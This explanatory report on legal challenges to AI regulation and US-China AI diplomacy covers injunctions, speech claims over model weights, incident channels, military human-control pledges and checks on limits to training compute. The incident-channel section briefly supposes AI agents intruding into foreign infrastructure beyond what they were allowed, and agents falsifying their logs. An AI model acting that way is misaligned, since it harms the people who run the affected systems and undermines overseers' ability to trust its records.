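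## How courts limit the other branches

Developers, their customers and the states can also ask a judge to cancel a government measure that goes beyond the law. In 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases that affect many of the federal tools for shaping AI, although neither was about AI. It rejected a power over tariffs that President Trump had claimed, and it gave him control over a commission that Congress had meant to be independent.

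### Who can sue, and what applies in the meantime

Anyone who challenges a government measure in a US federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the measure causes and a ruling could remedy. A developer that receives an order has standing, and a customer who loses access to a model usually does too. A person whose only complaint is that the government is handling AI badly does not have standing.

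The challenger can argue that officials lacked power under the statute, skipped a required step such as public comment, failed to give a reasonable explanation or violated the Constitution. Most such cases rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts review agencies' final decisions but not the president's. People who object to an executive order therefore usually sue the agency that carries it out.

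Because a full case can take years, challengers often ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure until the court decides the case. The judge considers whether the challenger will probably win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that a refusal does not mean the measure is lawful. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction against the federal government normally protects only those who sued, so a rival developer may need to bring its own case.

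| Dispute | Dates | What applied in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's emergency tariffs | Announced February 2025, struck down 20 February 2026 | The tariffs |
| Dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC | March 2025, upheld 29 June 2026 | Mostly the dismissal |
| California's law on training data | In force from 1 January 2026, still on appeal in July | The law |
| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | In force from 1 August 2026, blocked for now on 2 October | The law, for 62 days |

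Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings during the appeal. The government collected more than $200 billion before it lost, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). A frontier model may be out of date within months, so the decision on an injunction can matter more to its developer than the final judgment.

### Judges now decide what a statute means

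From 1984, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they can give weight to an agency's expertise. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term.

The change would make it harder for the Commerce Department to defend its claim that remote use of a model is an export. Before 2024, the department could have argued that the word "export" was unclear and its reading reasonable. It would now have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, although its own export bureau had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. The minimum standards for safety plans in the FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend, because the bill expressly requires a regulator to write them.

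The Court has also limited agencies' use of in-house judges, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that when the securities regulator seeks to fine someone for fraud, the accused is entitled to a jury. A new AI regulator might also have to go to court to fine a developer, as California's attorney general already must under SB 53.

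### Major questions and emergency powers

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), officials need clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political significance. The justices are most sceptical when officials claim a new power under an old law. A compulsory licence for frontier models under the Defense Production Act of 1950 would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. The reporting duty that President Biden based on the same act was easier to defend, because the act lets presidents demand information. According to Venable (2026), the Court has not settled what counts as "vast economic and political significance".

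In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a president could impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Seven small businesses and 12 states had sued in two cases that the Court combined. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax.

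Only three of those six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". A company facing an order with little basis in the text could win under either approach, but it might need the doctrine if the text arguably covers the order.

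In AI policy, the ruling puts charges at more risk than bans. The 1977 act lets a president "block" or "prohibit" certain dealings with foreigners, so an order against renting computing power to Chinese companies would fit its text much better than a fee on each rental. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. That may be why the government collects its 25% duty on Nvidia's H200 chips when they enter the United States, before they go on to China. Trump based that duty on a 1962 trade law that explicitly mentions duties.

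### Commissions under the president's control

In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from dismissal without good cause. It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders. The same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

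This ruling limits Congress. If Congress created a commission to license frontier models, a president could probably dismiss any member who refused a licence to a favoured company. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic now also depends on commissioners whom Trump can replace.

Congress could still require a supermajority vote for a commission to act, so that at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. That would make it harder to use the commission against a company the president disliked, but it could also prevent a quick response to a dangerous model.

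### Whether a model is speech

Under the First Amendment, how closely a judge scrutinises an AI law depends on what the law regulates. Lawfare explains that a law targeting the content of speech normally faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. Many rules on advertising and on what software does face intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient.

Source code has the best claim to protection as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed that his code was speech, partly because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The panel's opinion is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. Another appeals court protected source code in 2000. A year later, a third held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech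 but, applying intermediate scrutiny, allowed the government to restrict what the program did.

Weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision in *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, but the panel left that question open.

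The best contrary argument is that weights contain a developer's choices about what a model should say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared social media companies' choices about their feeds to a newspaper's editing. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on that ruling. The argument works well against a law about a model's political opinions, but less well against one about a model's ability to break into computers, which is hard to describe as the developer's message.

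When a person uses a model to write something, the output is probably protected as speech. Mark and Scher deny that the model has speech rights of its own. In the *Garcia* case, which concerned a boy's suicide, the judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Even if a chatbot's words are speech, the usual exceptions for fraud and incitement would apply.

### Licensing a release

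American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher treat classifying AI research as a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

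They think a licence to release a model could survive a court challenge, even if the model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a court. With those safeguards, a licence based on a test of the model's hacking ability would have a reasonable chance, but one based on the model's answers to political questions, as China's approval process partly is, would almost certainly fail. If Congress made the current federal review compulsory, its 30-day limit would help, but its secret criteria would be a serious weakness.

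### Open-weight models

The argument for protection is strongest when the model is open, because a ban would stop publication itself. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let a broad community examine models' behaviour and find vulnerabilities. On that view, weights resemble Bernstein's code, which experts exchanged to advance their field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues more simply that the technology is a *language* model, and that this should matter a good deal (quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

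The government's best reply is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards, so punishing misuse afterward may come too late. According to Lawfare, UK AISI found that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the frontier, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could soon appear in one that anyone can download. The government could also cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from US platforms (The Nation, 2025). But that law addressed control by a foreign adversary, so the ruling better supports restricting a Chinese model than an American one.

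The government would probably have the better case if it restricted a particular model that had failed a published safety test, such as one for the ability to attack power grids, but the publisher would if the government banned every open model above a compute threshold, since many of those models might be harmless. Officials would also need a statute that authorised the restriction, and the export regulations largely exempt published software. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a "narrow path" to federal regulation. The courts may not have to decide soon, because the federal review apparently leaves out open models. MacCarthy (2026) criticises this omission in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

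### Making companies publish safety information

Governments can usually require a company to state uncontroversial facts about its product, as on a food label. Courts are more likely to block a law that requires a company to give an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked a requirement that online companies report how their services might harm children, partly because it made them give opinions on a contested subject.

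SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts, such as the date of an incident, and assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly opinion. California could argue that each developer writes its own safety plan and need not adopt the state's view. Sending an assessment only to a regulator would protect trade secrets, but the state would still be compelling the developer to speak.

The closest test so far is xAI's challenge to another California law, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in late 2025, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The company argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took trade secrets without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge refused an injunction in March 2026 and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".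 A company with specific evidence of what it would lose might do better.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports the state on the speech claim in xAI's appeal. The institute defends free speech, so its position suggests that transparency laws need not conflict with free speech.

### Suits against state AI laws

The Justice Department's litigation task force can argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful, according to a January 2026 memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

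Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was apparently the first target. xAI sued on 9 April, and the court let the Justice Department join the case. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its Grok model says and would regulate business far outside Colorado. The department argued instead that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, which gave the challengers much of what they wanted without establishing that any of these arguments was right.

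xAI sued to challenge a Minnesota law against using AI to make sexual images of real people three days before the law took effect. On 4 September a federal judge refused an injunction, citing the strong public interest in the law and the company's delay of nearly three months (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). The Justice Department had filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*).

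The interstate commerce argument looks weaker than the speech argument. States may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farms in other states. According to the Harvard Law Review, courts have also moved away from the assumption that online services cannot vary by state. Frontier safety laws are a harder case because a developer trains one model for the whole country. Even so, it would be hard to argue that California favours local companies, since many of the developers it regulates are based there.

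### Measures that seldom reach a judge

Congress exempted export controls from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that receives an "is informed" letter can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

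Officials withdrew their letter while Legion's lawsuit was pending, but a withdrawal does not automatically end a case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the government had taken him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. But a customer who has regained access to a model has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

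Secret criteria are another obstacle, because a developer can't easily argue that its model falls below a classified threshold. In a 2014 case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms, an appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But under the current framework, a finding that a model is "covered" imposes no legal duty, so a court might decide that it has nothing to review. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order is an attempt to bypass judicial accountability.

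Informal requests are similarly hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech, but OpenAI chose to comply when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Customers who sued would have to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI's own judgement, had kept the model from them. Ball has asked who outside the developers would have standing to sue.

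A developer that needs licences and contracts has reason to avoid suing officials it will deal with again. Anthropic sued the Pentagon only after officials had tried to cut it off from a large part of its business.

### Review by the EU courts

A developer that receives a European Commission decision under the AI Act has about two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They interpret the law themselves but allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments.

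The European Commission must give reasons for its decisions and normally hear the company first, so a letter as thinly explained as the one Anthropic received in June would be easy to challenge in court. But the EU courts are less open to customers, who must show that a decision addressed to someone else affects them directly and individually. A company like Legion would struggle to show this.

A challenge does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders it, and judges rarely do so because of financial loss alone. A final ruling can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel did not finally defeat the fine until 2024.

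European judges also balance free expression against other interests, without the American presumption against rules on content. A duty to publish a risk assessment should therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge in the EU than in California.

### Designing a measure to survive review

A legislature should state explicitly which powers it wants officials to have. The FRONTIER Act would expressly let the commerce secretary suspend a model's release, so a developer could not argue that officials were reading a new power into an old trade law. The developer could still challenge a suspension on constitutional grounds. Congress could weaken that challenge by basing suspensions on dangerous capabilities that officials can test for, rather than on the opinions a model expresses.

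An emergency order should last only a short time, come with written reasons, and get a hearing soon after it takes effect. The bill's 45-day limit on provisional orders is useful for keeping them brief. If the test has to stay secret, the developer should at least get a summary of the result, and a judge should be able to see the rest.

Disclosure laws are least likely to be struck down when they require companies to report incidents, test results and security measures. Where a regulator needs a judgement about risk, the law should let the company state its own view. States should apply the same duties to local and outside companies and write each duty so that it can stand alone. If a court struck down the requirement to assess risks, developers would still have to report incidents.

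## Negotiating with other governments

The United States cannot make a Chinese developer report an escaped agent, but its diplomats can ask the Chinese government for help. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

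### What a foreign ministry can ask for

| Agreement | What it costs | Who must approve it in the United States | How the other side would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact channel for incidents | A few staff, and the embarrassment of admitting a failure | The president | It learns of an incident from its own systems or the press |
| Exchange of test results | Some secrecy about models and testing methods | The testing agency, and usually the developer | It may never notice, because a partner can leave results out |
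| Joint declaration | Embarrassment if the government breaks it | The president | Through intelligence or leaks |
| Common technical standards | Years of experts' time | Nobody, until a law or contract requires the standard | By testing the product or auditing the company |
| Treaty | A lasting legal limit on the country's own conduct | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Through whatever monitoring the treaty provides |
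| Inspection body | A large yearly budget, and foreigners at sensitive sites | The Senate, plus Congress for the money and for access to private sites | Inspectors find a discrepancy, or the country refuses them entry |

A president can also make a binding agreement without the Senate if he already has the power to carry it out. Presidents often prefer this because 67 Senate votes are hard to get, but a successor can then withdraw from the agreement more easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

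A declaration can work if the victims of a violation can detect it. In September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said China was breaking its promise. American officials could judge whether China was complying because the hacked companies had evidence on their own computers. Foreign companies would have no such evidence if a government broke a promise about how its own army uses AI.

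Exchanging test results is difficult, even among allies. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' consent. A cyber evaluation shows what a model can attack, so neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give the other its full results. Officials can, however, describe a testing method without revealing what it found. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

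### Two accounts of one agreement

American and Chinese trade officials held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The dialogue was the first only within the trade talks, since officials from the two countries had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement.

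Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel but described them differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the wording that the American side uses |
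| Global rules | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The UN should be the main channel |

The White House wording comes from a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the Chinese text alongside it. The difference over terminology is harmless, but the one over global rules makes a wider agreement that includes both countries less likely. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that, three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman restated the preference for the UN.

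Trump's remarks make it hard to tell what the leaders discussed. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (in Arabic), he told reporters afterwards that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. In the same remarks he described the talks on AI as lengthy but also said the two sides had not spent much time on the subject. In November he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The written texts are better evidence of what the governments accepted, and they contain no limit on either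 country's AI.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had read the White House deadline as a reference to that meeting, so the two countries loosely met it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says both sides had also confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade talks. Neither government appears to have reported by early December that this dialogue took place. It may have happened quietly, or the dispute over American chip rules may have delayed it.

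The channel is in a similar position. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before leaving for Shenzhen that the talks aimed to establish a direct line for serious incidents, which implies that none existed yet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

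### What an incident channel needs

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, an AI-assisted hack and a market crash would each need different officials, and the public texts do not specify which.

A harder problem is that a government can only pass on what it knows. Suppose AI agents from an American developer got into a Chinese power company's network by accident. Washington would want to tell Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered an attack. But a developer may take weeks to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, and no federal law requires it to report promptly. Chinese engineers would probably find the intrusion first. The useful call would then come from a Chinese official asking whether it was deliberate, and the American official would need to get logs from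 the developer that same day.

Beijing would also have to believe the answer, because a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident too. The developer's logs would help only if the agents had not falsified them. The two governments could agree in advance on what evidence each would provide, such as the times of the agents' actions and proof that the developer had shut them down.

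Finally, a crisis channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open than one between ministers. At the September summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists separately from the AI agreement.

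Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks gives it a senior negotiator and regular meetings, but also exposes it to trade disputes. Bessent leads on relations with China, and his department helped write the November rule on renting chips abroad, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. China has broken off safety talks over an unrelated dispute before, suspending arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

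### Human control in 2024 and 2026

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced another agreement, on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These promises differ in scope, because a small drone choosing a target could fall under the first but might not count as a major military action under the second.

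No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military promise would work in practice.

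Xi had made a narrower promise two years earlier. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, he and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement. It covers one decision that very few people in either country can take, so a breach would at least be easy to define. It also required almost no change from the United States, whose stated policy since 2022 had been to keep a human in control of nuclear use.

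Neither promise includes a way to check compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every suggestion within two seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording. The 2024 statement has a similar gap, because a president could personally order a launch in response to a false warning from an AI system.

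The 2024 statement is still the better model for a first agreement. It is short and public, and it rules out something neither government is known to want. The 2026 version could become more useful if the two militaries wrote down which decisions it covers.

### What the summits produced

Britain started a series of AI summits in 2023. None of them has produced a binding duty.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
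|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement, and safety promises by 16 companies | Signed | Did not sign the statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Broad declaration with more than 80 endorsements | Signed | Signed |

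More governments signed the summit declarations as the texts focused less on catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Later declarations put more weight on economic development and access to the technology. More governments wanted these, and neither required developers to do anything difficult.

The most practical result came in Seoul, where 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk would be too great for them to continue. California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The summit probably helped to make safety frameworks normal, but Anthropic had already published its first in 2023.

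### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

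The treaty becomes binding only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The United States signed under Biden, but two-thirds of the Senate seems unlikely to approve it soon.

The convention would require little of frontier developers even if it came into force. It binds states rather than companies, and each state can choose how to address private firms. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security work. The parties would report to each other and meet to discuss the reports, but there would be no inspectors or fines. The AI Act already contains much stricter duties for European developers.

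### The UN and the institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The panel has 40 experts, who summarize the evidence each year and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The dialogue lets every member state speak, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government or a company. AP reported that Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on AI in September 2026.

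The panel could still be useful to countries without a testing institute if its reports are specific enough. Unlike the institutes' network, the dialogue includes China and most developing countries, but so many participants will struggle to agree on anything precise.

Ten governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and renamed it a year later to emphasise measurement and evaluation. China is not a member. The members have run joint tests, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how differences in method change a model's score. This work is modest, but a later agreement would depend on it. If two countries promise not to release models above some level of hacking ability, they first need a test that gives the same result in both. The network has no binding force, and its members, including UK AISI, still rely on developers for access to models.

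### How to check a limit on training runs

A limit on the size of training runs would slow frontier AI more than any other agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would use more than 10^27 operations to train one model, ten times California's threshold. If Nvidia H200 chips achieved 40% of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, a run at that limit would need about 29 million chip-days, or 325,000 chips working for 90 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw very roughly 450 megawatts.

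1. **Agree on what to count.** The H200 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the two sides would need a common unit. They would also have to decide whether later fine-tuning counts, and whether to add the operations that another model used to generate training data. Without such rules, a developer could split one run into two.
2. **Find the chips.** Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identity number, and a registry would record its owner and location. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes such a registry with random audits.
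3. **Measure how owners use them.** Data centres would send auditors usage reports. Belfield describes a supplementary check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.
4. **Visit the sites.** Inspectors would compare the chips with the registry, look for tampering and check that the usage reports match.
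5. **Respond to a breach.** Somebody would have to decide whether a discrepancy was a violation, and what the other country could then do.

Random checks work well for chips on the registry, even in small numbers. If 325,000 of 5 million registered chips were being used for a secret training run, 50 random checks would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The auditor would still have to distinguish training from ordinary work for customers, which also keeps chips busy.

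The checks don't cover chips missing from the registry. Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If each matched an H200 and somebody gathered them all in one place, they could complete the forbidden run in about seven months. Huawei's chips would be even harder to count without China's help, because their manufacturer would report to Beijing. The two countries would also have to trust each other about military sites, where neither would welcome inspectors.

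Satellites could find a new 450-megawatt site by its large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they could not show whether it was being used to train a model or serve customers. A developer could also split a training run among smaller sites, although the connections between them would slow the training.

Each country's own regulator would probably do most of the counting, and an international agency would check the regulator. American companies would fear that foreign inspectors might steal their methods, and Chinese officials would fear espionage too. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Threatening to cut off chips is credible against a country that imports them, but the threat would be weak against China if Chinese chips improved, and few countries would dare to make it against the United States.

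A cruder limit might be easier to agree on. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, partly because satellites could count silos. A cap on the electricity used at any one data centre would similarly limit something that can be observed from outside. But it would also restrict data centres that don't train AI, and a developer with better algorithms could do more with the same electricity.

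### The nuclear comparison

Governments already have a system for monitoring a dangerous technology with civilian uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

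Belfield argues that frontier AI should in one respect be easier to control than nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59.

But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across many sites. His case has weakened since 2024, because the size of a training run has become a poorer guide to capability. A limit based on today's methods would have to be lowered often, and each change might require a new negotiation.

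A thief can copy a model's stolen weights any number of times, unlike a stolen bomb, and inspectors who arrive after the training run can't undo the copying. An international limit on AI training therefore has to stop a prohibited run before it finishes. A run lasts weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to act.

The nuclear treaty let the five states that already had weapons keep them, while the others agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian technology. That division would not help with AI, because a limit would have to restrain the two leading countries first, and the treaty has done little to restrain the five. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

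The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres it might inspect, so money would not be the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that the United States believes it is winning, and a limit would hurt the leader most. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that confidence in the lead gives Trump room for talks, but that an arms-control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

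### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they have some leverage over foreign developers that have customers in their countries. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to training on personal data and an age check. Italy got these changes without an AI law of its own or an agreement with the United States.

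In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok within a day of each other, after people had used it to make sexual images of real people. The company announced new restrictions that week, and Malaysia restored access before the end of the month. Regulators in Europe and California were also pressing xAI, so the two bans may not have been decisive.

In both cases the company could fix the problem for its product cheaply. A country with a medium-sized market is much less likely to make a developer cancel a training run, because the developer could leave. The EU is large enough to ask for more. A country that blocks a model also deprives its own businesses of it, as happened to the customers of Fable 5 when Washington cut them off.

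A few countries control supplies that AI developers need. Taiwan makes the chips, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and the Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports of chipmaking machines. China has shown how strong such a position can be. In late 2025 the United States suspended its export rule on companies' affiliates as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals. South Korea or Taiwan would take a far greater risk by threatening to withhold supplies, since each depends on the United States for its defence and its companies would lose the sales.

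A supplier could more plausibly attach a small condition to its sales, such as requiring buyers to report where chips go or to promise to warn the supplier of incidents. If several suppliers asked for the same thing, a developer could not easily get better terms from one by threatening to buy from another.

Governments could also share the cost of expertise. Ten countries could pay for an institute the size of UK AISI for about £6.6 million a year each. They could jointly ask developers for the right to be told directly and quickly when an agent enters a system on their territory, a right Australia lacked. OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse because it has already promised to notify affected parties immediately.

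### Diplomacy against the five tests

Governments have ample authority to negotiate but may be unable to deliver what they promise. Trump could promise China a warning within a day, for example, but no statute requires developers to tell him about the danger. A treaty would need Senate approval and then probably a law to apply it to companies.

Negotiators get good information only when the other side agrees to provide it or when they can check with their own instruments. Two presidents can announce a contact channel in an afternoon, and once it exists, it allows fast communication. The Council of Europe convention took about two years to write, and bringing it into force has taken longer.

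A government has leverage when it controls something another government wants. China wants chips from the United States, which wants minerals from China. Exchanging safety promises for these goods could produce a larger agreement, but either side might abandon its promises when the trade dispute returned. Promises that both countries would want to keep without a trade deal should last longer, even through a change of president.

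The two governments are therefore most likely to agree on a narrow, verifiable promise about an event they both fear. Each could promise to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from one of its developers had entered the other's critical infrastructure. Neither government gains from an accidental crisis, and the affected country could check the warning against its own records. To keep this promise, the US government would first need a law requiring developers to report such intrusions to it.
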